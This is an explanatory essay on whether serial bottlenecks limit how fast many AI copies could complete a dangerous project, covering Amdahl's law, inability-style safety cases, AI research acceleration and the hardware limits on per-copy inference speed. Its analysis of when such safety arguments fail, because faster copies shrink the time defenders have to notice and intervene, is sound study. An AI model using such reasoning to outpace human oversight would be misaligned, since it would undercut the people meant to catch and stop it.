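# Faster AI inference and the argument that serial bottlenecks limit AI danger

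## What is a serial bottleneck, and how does it become an argument that an AI is not dangerous?

A serial bottleneck is the chain of steps in a task that must happen one after another. It sets the minimum time the task can take, no matter how many workers take part. The idea comes from computer engineering, and in AI safety it supports the argument that an AI is not dangerous because, even if someone runs thousands of copies of it, they can only speed up a dangerous project so much if some steps have to wait for others. The strength of this argument depends partly on how fast a single copy works.

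A kitchen might have to serve soup to four hundred people. Ten cooks can peel carrots ten times as fast as one, but they can't divide up the seasoning. Someone has to taste the soup, add salt, stir and taste again, and a second cook at the pot only gets in the way. Before any of that, the stock has to simmer for three hours, no matter what anyone does.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Inference means running a finished model. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one running copy of the model produces for one request. Instance count is the number of copies running at the same time. Aggregate throughput is the tokens per second summed over all copies, which is roughly serial speed times instance count. A thousand copies at 50 tokens per second together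 produce 50,000 tokens per second, but an unbroken chain of reasoning 30,000 tokens long still takes ten minutes, because a single copy has to write it from beginning to end. An external wait is time that passes while something other than the model works, such as a program, an experiment, a person or a physical process.

A faster cook finishes the seasoning sooner and makes no difference to the simmering. More cooks help with neither.

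### Amdahl's law

The usual way to put numbers on this is Amdahl's law. Let s be the serial fraction, the share of a task's original duration that goes to steps which must follow one another (seasoning and simmering both count), and let N be the number of workers. Take the original duration as 1. The serial part still takes s. The remainder, 1 − s, divides among the workers and takes (1 − s)/N. The speedup is the old duration over the new one:

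speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If sequential steps take up 5% of a task's time (s = 0.05), 20 copies finish the task in 0.05 + 0.95/20 = 0.0975 of the original time, which is about 10 times faster. A hundred copies make it about 17 times faster, and a thousand make it 19.6 times faster. The speedup can never exceed 20, because the sequential steps still take 5% of the original time however many copies share the rest. Returns diminish early, since with 20 copies the sequential steps already take up more than half of the new duration.

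The law takes its name from Amdahl (1967), a conference paper by Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM, that contains no equations. Amdahl was arguing against the view that computers could advance only by connecting many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went to "housekeeping", or moving data around, and that this work appeared to be sequential. A specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to reduce it threefold, so housekeeping alone would limit any parallel machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate.

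Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote out the formula and objected that people who get more processors take on larger problems, in which the parallel part of the work grows while the serial part hardly does. On a machine with 1,024 processors, he and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on problems enlarged in this way, where the fixed-size formula would allow about 200 at best. These larger speedups depend on having more work to do, so they don't help someone who needs one particular job finished sooner.

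Teams of AI agents (language models that run programs and edit files on their own) also roughly follow the law. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed teams of one to five identical agents on a job of twenty programming subtasks. In one version eighteen of the subtasks were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in the most serial version sixteen depended on one another. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, so the agents lost little time to coordination. Extra agents barely sped up the mostly serial jobs. They sped up the mostly parallel jobs the most, though by less than the formula allows, mainly because of two of the three models tested. The researchers compared each team with a single agent running the same model, so the experiment varied the number of agents but not their speed.

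### Safety cases and inability arguments

The bottleneck idea becomes a safety argument through the safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument for why the risk from a safety-critical system is acceptable. Nuclear plants, railways and airlines have long used safety cases. For AI systems, the simplest version is the inability argument: the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, even with every safeguard removed. The paper contrasts inability with control, where safeguards stop the system from causing the harm, and with trustworthiness, where the system could cause the harm but reliably will not. According to the paper, developers in 2024 relied largely on inability arguments.

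They did so mostly without saying it. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the same work, which it co-wrote, points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument. The template sets out the steps for cyberattacks. It starts with specific ways the AI could cause harm, such as helping a technical novice find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It concentrates on the easiest attacks, because a system that fails at those will very probably fail at harder ones. Then it substitutes test exercises for each attack and looks at the AI's scores. The institute, a British government body, cautions that confidence in any inability argument should fall as scores approach the level that would count as dangerous.

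A test of this kind measures whether the model can do something. According to the bottleneck argument, even if the model can do it, no number of copies could finish the whole project soon enough. This makes it an inability argument about pace.

### The argument, written out

Put as premises, it goes like this:

1. The dangerous project contains steps that must follow one another, and these take up a serial fraction s of the time that one copy would need for the whole.
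2. Extra copies do not shorten those steps.
3. So the project takes at least s times its original duration, however many copies work on it.
4. That is too long for the project to do the harm in question, because somebody would notice and step in, or because the opportunity would pass.

The conclusion is that the system does not pose this particular danger, even if many copies run at once. The arithmetic comes from Amdahl's law, but the judgement that some number of weeks is too long depends on how quickly one believes defenders notice and act.

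The list omits the assumption that each copy keeps working at the speed it had when the project was first timed. Suppose a project would take one copy 1,000 hours, and 5% of that work is serial. Unlimited copies would cut the time to 50 hours. If those 50 hours consist of the model's own thinking, and the company that runs the model finds a way to serve each copy ten times faster, they become 5. If they consist of cells growing in a dish, they stay 50, and the argument is as strong as before. Amdahl's ceiling does not reflect this speedup because it is a ratio. If every step runs ten times faster, extra copies can still speed up the project by at most a factor of twenty, but starting from 100 hours instead of 1,000.

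Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel machines was wasted without "achievements in sequential processing rates of very nearly the same magnitude". He saw a faster single processor as the way past the limit, so he was not assuming that single-processor speed would stay fixed.

Published safety cases rarely spell out the bottleneck argument like this, and they hardly ever include the premise about speed. Parts of the reasoning appear instead, often in support of milder conclusions than "not dangerous".

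### Where the reasoning turns up

The closest a formal capability assessment comes to this argument is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. One of the company's danger thresholds is AI that dramatically accelerates AI development, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic nonetheless estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, because promising ideas also need computing power to test them at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. This was one of several reasons for concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold; the main one was that it did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. The argument also differs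 from the serial one, since the limit is computing power rather than steps that must happen in order. Both describe one input speeding up while another limits the total, but Anthropic's calculation does not include how fast a copy of Claude runs.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply published that same month by the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputed the fourfold figure. Its author guessed, with low confidence, that the model had sped up the staff's labour by about 1.55 times, and would have found a fourfold gain alarming.

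The April verdict is now out of date. In early November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from that report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. According to *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026), the evidence behind the METR report included informal staff accounts of a twelvefold gain in productivity. The April card implied that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly fortyfold gain. If the staff accounts are right, either computing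 power held progress back much less than Anthropic had estimated, or something besides AI contributed to the doubling.

O'Shei, a software developer and teacher, still thinks the bottleneck holds. He argues that engineers may now write scripts and fix failures in hours instead of days, but checking whether an idea works still takes computing time, electricity and clean data, so the bottleneck moves there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says human review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, though it expects AI development to keep accelerating. In the forecasting model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the bottleneck is the research tasks that AI cannot yet do. These tasks eventually limit the gains from making automated work cheaper and more plentiful, an effect economists know from William Baumol's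 work. Better models, however, can take over some of those tasks. The bottleneck in that model therefore prevents runaway progress through cheaper, more plentiful automated work but not through more capable AI, so it does not show that AI is safe.

Commentary on teams of agents applies Amdahl's law most explicitly, and the serial part there is usually human work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats agents as the processors and human thinking about unfamiliar problems as the serial fraction. Surfing Complexity's *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you*, a blog post on software operations, predicts that companies will keep adding agents until the human work of coordinating them becomes the limit. Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, caps the speedup at 1/H, where H is the share of the work that needs human judgement. If people account for 40% of the time, no agent can make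 the whole job more than 2.5 times faster. In his example, an agent researches a topic for two hours and a person then spends half an hour reviewing the result. If the research took thirty seconds instead, the agent would be 240 times faster, but the whole job would be only about five times faster because the review would still take half an hour.

This is the strongest form of the bottleneck argument, because faster tokens do not speed up the slow step. But Mathews also denies that H is fixed. Each time a person's correction becomes an automatic test, the next round needs less human work, although he expects teams to use the gain to take on harder projects that raise the human share again.

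The technology writer Naam makes a related but separate argument. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) grants that more agents solve many problems faster, but doubts that they can solve much harder ones. He cites evidence of diminishing returns, such as OpenAI using 124 times as many tokens per researcher and getting 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If he is right, extra copies bring diminishing returns even when no step has to wait for another.

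Hardly any of these writers say what they hold constant. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted chip design, does. In its example, writing a candidate design takes up 20% of a project, AI does this part 20 times faster, and everything else remains unchanged. The project then finishes only 1.235 times faster, and even an infinitely fast generator would raise that to no more than 1.25. The paper calls this an illustration and doesn't claim that 20% is the true figure. It also notes that the result changes if agents speed up specification, debugging or verification as well. If the accelerated share rose from 20% to 80%, the same formula would give a maximum speedup of 5 times.

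## Why must the speed of one copy be counted separately from the number of copies?

Amdahl's formula has a term for the number of workers but none for the speed of each one. That is enough to compare machines that differ only in how many processors they have. But a company running a language model can change both the number of copies and the speed of each copy, and the two changes shorten different parts of a job.

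### A formula with both in it

When one copy of a model does a whole job alone at some baseline speed, the hours it takes fall into three groups. X is external waiting. S is sequential thinking, in which each step needs the result of the step before. P is divisible thinking, which separate copies could do at the same time. The job takes X + S + P hours.

Now put N copies on the job, each v times as fast as the baseline. The waiting still takes X hours. The sequential thinking goes through one copy at a time, so extra copies don't help with it, but that copy writes v times as fast and needs only S/v. The divisible thinking gains from both changes and takes P/(N·v). If the three parts come one after another, and splitting the work costs nothing, the job takes

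T = X + S/v + P/(N·v)

With v fixed at 1, this is Amdahl's law written in hours, with a serial fraction of (X + S)/(X + S + P). That fraction combines X and S, so predicting the effect of speed requires separating them.

Unlimited copies would remove only the last term, leaving a time of X + S/v, whereas unlimited speed would remove both thinking terms and leave only X, even if a single copy did all the work.

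In a made-up job, X = 20 hours, S = 100 hours and P = 880 hours. One copy at baseline speed needs 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

| Copies (N) | Speed of each (v) | Aggregate throughput (N·v) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 hours |
| 1,400 | 1 | 1,400 | about 121 hours |
| 14,000 | 1 | 14,000 | about 120 hours |
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 90 hours |
| 100 | 14 | 1,400 | about 28 hours |

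The 1,400 baseline copies finish all the divisible work in 38 minutes, but only one of them can work on the hundred hours of sequential thinking while the other 1,399 sit idle. Ten times as many copies would save another 34 minutes. A hundred copies at 14 times the speed finish in about 28 hours, because the sequential thinking takes 7 hours instead of 100. Even a single copy at that speed, with a hundredth of the 1,400 copies' throughput, would finish sooner than any number of baseline copies, which can never take less than 120 hours.

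If K is the aggregate throughput, N·v, the formula becomes T = X + S/v + P/K, and throughput affects only the last term. At a throughput of 1,400, this job could take 121 hours or 28, depending on the speed of each copy, or just under 21 if a single copy somehow ran at 1,400 times the baseline speed.

The number of tokens doesn't show how long the project will take either. If the baseline is 50 tokens per second, the 980 hours of thinking come to about 176 million tokens, however many copies write them. Someone who knows that a group bought 176 million tokens, or that its machines can produce 70,000 tokens per second, still can't tell whether the project will take five days or a little over one. A total token count therefore can't support or refute a bottleneck claim without estimates of how much of the thinking is sequential and how fast one copy runs.

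The same distinction applies to hardware. Steinhardt's post *How fast can we perform a forward pass* considers only the time a machine takes to do the computation for one token, regardless of how many such computations run in parallel. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, serving many requests at once is much easier than producing the tokens of a single request faster.

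The formula is a simplification. In a real project some waiting overlaps with thinking, as when a cook chops vegetables while the stock simmers, which makes the formula overestimate T. Splitting work among copies also takes time that the formula leaves out, which makes it underestimate T. The boundary between S and P depends partly on how well people organise the job.

### When copies can stand in for speed

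More copies fully substitute for speed when a job consists of independent attempts. If any of a thousand keys might open a lock, ten people with a hundred keys each do as well as one person who works ten times as fast. Searching through many candidates works well only when someone can easily recognise the right one, as when a lock opens.

Some work that looks sequential could be done by copies in parallel. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) had two reasoning models either revise their own answer forty times in a row or write ten separate answers. For the same number of tokens, the separate answers included a correct one considerably more often than the revisions did. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) finds no earlier work showing that off-the-shelf models do better by revising than by starting afresh, and attributes this to a tendency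 to fall back on the same answers. The forty revisions were in effect repeated tries at one problem, which copies could have made at the same time.

Chess programs are a middle case. *Useful data* gives test results from the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine. In very fast games, with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, eight threads (parallel workers on one machine) beat a single thread by 327 points on Elo, the chess rating scale. But the eight threads lost by 66 points to a single thread that had eight times as long to think. The developers estimate that the threads achieved about 83% of what the extra time did. Parallel search becomes less efficient as threads are added. In another test, 64 threads had to examine about twice as many positions as one thread to play equally well. It becomes more efficient as games get longer. Most of the work of searching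 a chess position divides well, at least among workers that share their results continually.

Extra copies can't substitute for speed when each step needs the previous step's result. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a puzzle of this type. The model gets a jumbled list of links between numbered points, which form two separate paths of equal length. It has to say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. The paper assumes that a model can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time. One copy that follows the path to its end always gets the answer. But a copy that can make fewer than about half as many lookups as the path has links is right exactly half the time, and a majority vote among a million such copies is no more accurate.

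The researchers also tried paths with forks, where the number of copies needed grows exponentially with the number of forks if each copy has somewhat less than three quarters of the budget that would be enough for one long chain. The assumption about lookups is a heuristic, but tests on actual models, including a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, showed a similar pattern. Over some range, a small cut in the length of the reasoning required a large increase in the number of copies to make up for it.

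But these copies never communicate. If they could, each might trace a short stretch of the path from a different starting point, and then they could repeatedly join the stretches in pairs, which takes far fewer rounds than following the whole path step by step. A problem may therefore look serial only because nobody has found a way to divide it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems resist efficient division, such as physical simulation and making decisions in sequence.

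The same happens with more ordinary tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long, step-by-step tasks. At each step, Google's small model Gemma 3 either reasoned before answering or gave many quick answers and took a vote, using about as many tokens in total. Voting helped slightly, but far less than reasoning did. The paper contrasts this with mathematics and common-sense questions, where earlier work had found many parallel answers to be highly competitive.

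Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in a game, where each move depends on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. The researchers attribute this to teams having to compress what each member knows into messages, which uses part of the fixed budget. They measured quality rather than time, but finishing sooner doesn't help if the plan is wrong. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds that efficiency does not rise in proportion to the number of agents, and suggests that structured coordination keeps the overhead down.

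### The parallelization exponent

Research lies somewhere between the lock and the path. Two teams can follow different ideas at once, but they also repeat each other's work and wait for each other's results. Economists usually summarize this with one number, the parallelization exponent λ. With N times as many researchers, research goes N^λ times as fast, so if λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls λ by its older name, the stepping-on-toes parameter.

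In a forum discussion of how far automated researchers could speed up AI development, one participant set λ, the exponent on the number of workers, to 0.4, about the harshest value they had heard of. At that value, fifty times as many workers do about as much as the original workers would if each were five times as fast, since 50^0.4 is about 4.8. Matching a 14-fold gain in speed would take 14^2.5, or about 730, times as many workers.

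Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary AI companies that differ in headcount and, separately, in how much time their staff have to work. Their guess about how headcount affects the speed of work is equivalent to an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Each step therefore speeds up the work by about three times, although the first multiplies the staff by five and the second by fifty.

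Measured values may be lower still. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, fifty times the resources would give a little over twice the pace. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias. The estimates vary a lot, and tend to be higher, for instance, in studies that measure resources by the number of research workers.

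An exponent estimated from human research may not apply to copies of a model. When a field of research grows quickly, salaries rise and the newcomers are on average less able than the people already there, which makes the returns to extra spending look worse. Copies of a model don't have these problems. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that copies can start with identical knowledge and share their records without years of training, but that current copies also share their biases. He thinks one Einstein working with one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

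Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, makes a more basic objection that a constant exponent puts no limit on how much extra researchers can speed up a project. With λ = 0.4, enough researchers could finish any project in as short a time as one likes. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He says more computing power lets researchers run more streams of experiments at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips shorten each stream. He thinks better tools will raise the limit over time, and that there has been little research on how fast. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

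Until someone does, the exponent is a rough guide. It is a penalty for dividing work among more researchers, so it should apply to the number of researchers, not to their speed. *Efficiency vs Capability* applies it to research effort as a whole. A model built that way treats researchers who work twice as fast as if there were twice as many of them, and so understates the effect of speed.

If the penalty applies only to the number of copies, the pace of research is proportional to v·N^λ, where v is the speed of each copy and N is the number of copies. With λ = 0.4, replacing 1,400 baseline copies with 100 copies that each run 14 times as fast leaves total throughput unchanged but makes research almost five times as fast. The advantage grows as λ falls, so the speed of each copy matters more if large numbers of AI researchers get in each other's way.

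### The argument that speed will matter more than numbers

A post on an AI forum predicts that running each copy faster will matter much more than running more copies. For simplicity, the prediction covers only fields where a test takes less than a second and costs less than a cent, such as pure mathematics and software. The post argues that new ideas build on old ones, so a thinker who has an idea, tests it and learns from the result gets further than a crowd that produces many ideas at once and then queues to test them. It also argues from history that there is little evidence that a country with ten times the population produces ten times the ideas, while a hundred years of research clearly produces more than ten years.

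The original version of the post estimated that a model thinks 30,000 times faster than a person. It compared a model that needs about 10 microseconds per token with human speech, at about three tokens per second. After Ryan Greenblatt objected to the numbers, the author cut the figure to about 100. The 10 microseconds was the time for one layer of the model, and every token has to pass through all the layers in order, which takes 1 to 10 milliseconds according to the Steinhardt estimates that the post uses. At 30,000 times human speed, a model would do about 80 years of thinking in a day, compared with a little over three months' worth at 100 times. Even the lower figure may overstate the model's advantage, since people might think faster than they talk, as the author acknowledges.

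The correction changes the size of the advantage but not the reasons for preferring faster copies to more copies. However, the limit on test time matters more than it seems to. Suppose each step takes ten seconds of thinking and one second of testing. A model that thinks a hundred times faster takes 1.1 seconds per step, so the process is only ten times faster. Testing now takes up nearly all of that time, even though a one-second test would count as almost fast enough to ignore under the post's rule.

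### Diminishing returns to thinking longer

The historical part of the argument also assumes that more thinking keeps improving results. Critics on the same forum have pointed to chess engines, where each extra stretch of thinking time improves play less than the one before.

Chess is useful evidence because researchers can measure playing strength precisely. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. A player with that lead can expect to score about 80% of the points. The figure for Go was 246. Each further gain of that size therefore takes another tenfold increase in computing power. These figures count computing power from both faster processors and more processors, so they don't isolate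 the effect of serial speed.

In newer engines, the gains shrink with each tenfold increase in search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a neural chess engine that gained 1,593 points by searching ahead instead of playing its first choice without search. The last tenfold increase, up to 100,000 positions per move, contributed only 137 of those points. In the Stockfish tests, giving a single thread eight times as long added about 390 points in the ten-second games and 218 in the one-minute games.

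Some of that decline comes from the rating scale, because strong engines draw with each other more often and draws shrink rating differences. *Useful data* reports a match between two versions of Stockfish in which the newer one led by 165 points from one set of opening positions and by 108 from another, with the same time limits. Still, the general pattern also appears outside games. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by about a third of a degree and raised scores for predicting protein shapes by 6.7 points out of 100.

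The reply on the forum was that human research also has diminishing returns. Scientific theory in 2110 may not be much more impressive than theory in 2100, but having either in 2031 would be an enormous jump. On this view, fast AI has the same diminishing returns as human researchers but makes the same progress sooner.

The reply is right about how long a given piece of work takes. A chess engine that runs ten times faster finds the same move in a tenth of the time, with no diminishing returns. It gains the 242 points by using all of its old thinking time to look for a better move. Bottleneck arguments are usually about how long a particular project takes, and the time that project needs for sequential thinking shrinks by the full factor v. The chess results are instead relevant to how much harder a project a faster model could complete by the same deadline, and the improvement may be disappointing.

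The reply also assumes that the speed of thinking limited historical progress. The critic who raised the chess comparison agreed that AI would speed up history, but suspected that returns could be even worse outside games if the work needs experimental data that arrives at a fixed rate. A fast model would then spend most of its extra time running simulations while it waited for the next result, and the flattening curve from chess would be a better guide to how much that time helps.

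## What sets how fast one copy can produce tokens, and what does extra speed cost?

The speed of a single copy, v in the formula above, depends on how quickly a machine can fetch the model from memory and how quickly its chips can pass partial results to one another. A provider can shorten both delays by using more chips and serving fewer customers at once, but this makes each token more expensive. It also works only up to a limit, and going much faster requires a different kind of chip.

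### Why writing is slower than reading

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. To predict a token, the machine runs the text through every layer in order, multiplying by that layer's weights, in what is called a forward pass. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

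Inference starts with prompt processing. The machine has the whole prompt in advance, so it can run thousands of tokens through the model's layers together. It saves some intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them later. The pass ends by predicting the first token of the answer.

In the next stage, decoding, the machine adds the new token to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next one, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each pass needs the token that the previous one produced, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes, one after another.

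Each pass needs all the weights, which sit in memory chips beside the processor. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reads its memory at about 3.3 terabytes per second, so fetching 140 gigabytes of weights takes 42 milliseconds. The multiplication for one token takes about 0.14 milliseconds. A chip decoding a single request would therefore spend more than 99% of its time waiting for weights. Gschwind, in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*, calls such work memory-bound. Prompt processing is different because the chip fetches the weights once and uses them for every token of the prompt.

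The same trick works for decoding if the tokens come from different customers. The machine fetches the weights once and uses them to write one more token for each of several hundred requests, and the number of requests is called the batch size. On an H100, the arithmetic for about 300 requests takes as long as one fetch of the weights, so a pass takes the same time with a batch of 300 as with a batch of one. At a rental price of $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $24 with a batch of one and 8 cents with a batch of 300.

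### How many chips to use for one copy

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a set of equations that predict how fast a provider can serve a given model and at what cost. The simplest covers one chip and short prompts. Let W be the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth (bytes read per second), C the arithmetic operations per second and b the batch size. Then

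time per token = the larger of pW/B and 2Wb/C

The left-hand term is the time to fetch the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. They are equal when b = pC/2B, which gives the figure of about 300. A smaller batch leaves arithmetic capacity unused without making anyone's tokens arrive sooner, and a larger one delays everyone's tokens.

One H100 running Llama 3 70B at 16 bits would produce 1/0.0424, or about 24, tokens per second for each request. This case is hypothetical because the weights wouldn't fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

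A provider can split the weights among G chips, so that each reads only its own share. But the chips then have to combine their partial results before they can go on to the next multiplication. A standard layer has four multiplications in a row, each followed by an exchange. Erdil arranges the chips in a grid, so that each exchange involves about √G of them, and counts 2(√G − 1) hops from chip to chip at roughly one microsecond per hop. With L layers, r exchanges per layer and h seconds per hop, the time becomes

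time per token = 2Lrh(√G − 1) + pW/(GB)

For this model, Lrh is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds, and the formula reduces to 0.64 × (√G − 1) + 42.4/G milliseconds. The table gives the result for several numbers of chips, with the batch held at 300.

| Chips (G) | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second | Cost per token (one chip = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 | 1.0 |
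| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 | 7.8 |

Adding chips helps a great deal at the start, then less, and finally makes things worse. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the fastest arrangement:

G = (pW / (LrhB))^(2/3) = (42.4/0.32)^(2/3) ≈ 26

With 26 chips, a token takes about 4.3 milliseconds, or 235 tokens per second (Erdil's table lists 234). This is the maximum speed for H100s in this model, because each additional chip adds more communication delay than it saves in reading time.

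The cost per token is the number of chips times the time, divided by the batch size. Twenty-six chips for 4.26 milliseconds is 2.6 times as much chip time as one chip for 42.4 milliseconds, and the ratio approaches 3 as models get larger. Erdil says that getting ten times the speed for less than three times the cost isn't realistic. The formula counts the delay before data arrives but assumes that the connections between chips can carry unlimited amounts of data. Traffic grows with the batch size, so a provider that wants fast tokens also has to shrink the batch, which spreads the cost over fewer customers.

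Erdil's full model accounts for that traffic, some fixed delays, and memory rarely reaching its advertised speed. It gives a top speed of 152 tokens per second for the same language model on H100s, even with the weights compressed to 8 bits.

The fastest commercial service on Nvidia chips in spring 2024 ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second and charged 90 cents per million tokens. That speed is within a factor of two of the simple formula's ceiling. Under the full model, however, a service can't reach that speed at that price if each pass yields one token. Erdil concludes that the provider must have used speculative decoding, in which a drafter that needs little compute proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, or something similar. The simple formula matches the market partly by luck, because it leaves out both a method that speeds service up and several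 delays that slow it down.

The formula is more useful for estimating how much hardware improvements help. The shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the cube root of pW/B, so doubling the memory bandwidth cuts that time by only about 20%, and halving the delay between chips cuts it by about 37%. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips up to the H100 raised speed by around 25% at a given cost.

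As a rule of thumb, a model's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of weights. If a model with 8 billion weights runs at 400 tokens per second, one with 70 billion should run at about 135 and one with 405 billion at about 56. Erdil found that providers' speeds were close to these. He also cites Google's measurements on its own chips, which follow the same curve, with 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

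The formula also explains why a provider can't indefinitely keep quadrupling speed with each doubling of cost, a puzzle raised in Steinhardt's post on forward passes. Matrix multiplications divide so well that this would be possible in theory, but the delay between chips prevents it.

### Mixture-of-experts models and long contexts

Llama 3 70B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, has about 700 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for any one token.

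Using only a few experts per token cuts the arithmetic far more than it cuts the reading from memory. If each token uses one expert in eight, a single request needs an eighth of the expert weights, but 10 requests together need about 74% of them and 32 requests about 99%, because different tokens go to different experts. With a large batch, the machine therefore reads nearly the whole model to do a small part of its arithmetic. Spreading out that reading takes a batch of about 300 × 8 = 2,400 requests instead of 300.

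Chips that hold different experts exchange much less data than chips that split up a single multiplication. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3 reaches at most 215 tokens per second on H100s, while Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with far fewer weights, reaches 122. Both figures assume speculative decoding and ignore cost. A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to how fast one copy can run.

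Long contexts (the text a model has to take into account) are a bigger problem, because for each new token the machine reads the request's whole key-value cache as well as the weights, and customers can't share a cache the way they share weights. Erdil calculates that the cache for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, takes up about 360 kilobytes per token of context. A request with 100,000 tokens of context therefore needs 36 gigabytes read for every token written. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than about seven such requests in a batch, the machine spends more time reading caches than weights. Reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million tokens at $2 an hour, and a larger batch doesn't reduce this cost.

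Contexts of that length are now ordinary for AI agents. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found a median context of around 96,000 tokens across about 432,000 requests from coding agents. Some newer models reduce the problem by compressing the cache. DeepSeek-V3 needs only about 60 kilobytes per token of context, a sixth of Mistral's figure, but the compression requires extra arithmetic.

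### Why standard service runs at 50 to 70 tokens per second

Providers could run models faster than they do, but they choose their usual speed based on cost. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and previously worked on AI chips and software at Google, explained this choice in a blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Reiner Pope*, April 2026).

A provider pays for all the memory on its chips, so it wants to fill that memory with the model's weights and the caches of as many requests as will fit. One forward pass reads the whole memory once, which takes the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin chips have 288 gigabytes and read 20 terabytes per second, so a pass takes about 15 milliseconds. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so a pass takes 24 milliseconds. If each pass yields one token per request, each request gets about 69 tokens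 per second on Rubin and 41 on the H100. A longer pass has no benefit, because it would only leave time to read the same memory again. A shorter pass would require leaving some of the memory empty, so fewer customers would share the cost.

Memory capacity and bandwidth have grown at similar rates, and Pope says the ratio of capacity to bandwidth has stayed near 20 milliseconds over many generations of memory. That would explain why newer chips haven't made standard service much faster. Batching also adds little delay. A request that just misses a batch waits only about 20 milliseconds, because the next pass starts then whether or not its batch is full.

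Observed speeds fit Pope's rule quite well. Goedecke's *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* put both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at about 65 tokens per second in early 2026. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for the later Claude Opus 5. Xie and colleagues measured around 40 for Opus 4.6 inside Anthropic's coding tool. But the fit doesn't prove that Pope has the mechanism right. The companies don't publish their batch sizes, and if they use speculative decoding, as Goedecke is confident they do, each pass yields more than one token, so at these speeds it must take longer than Pope's rule suggests.

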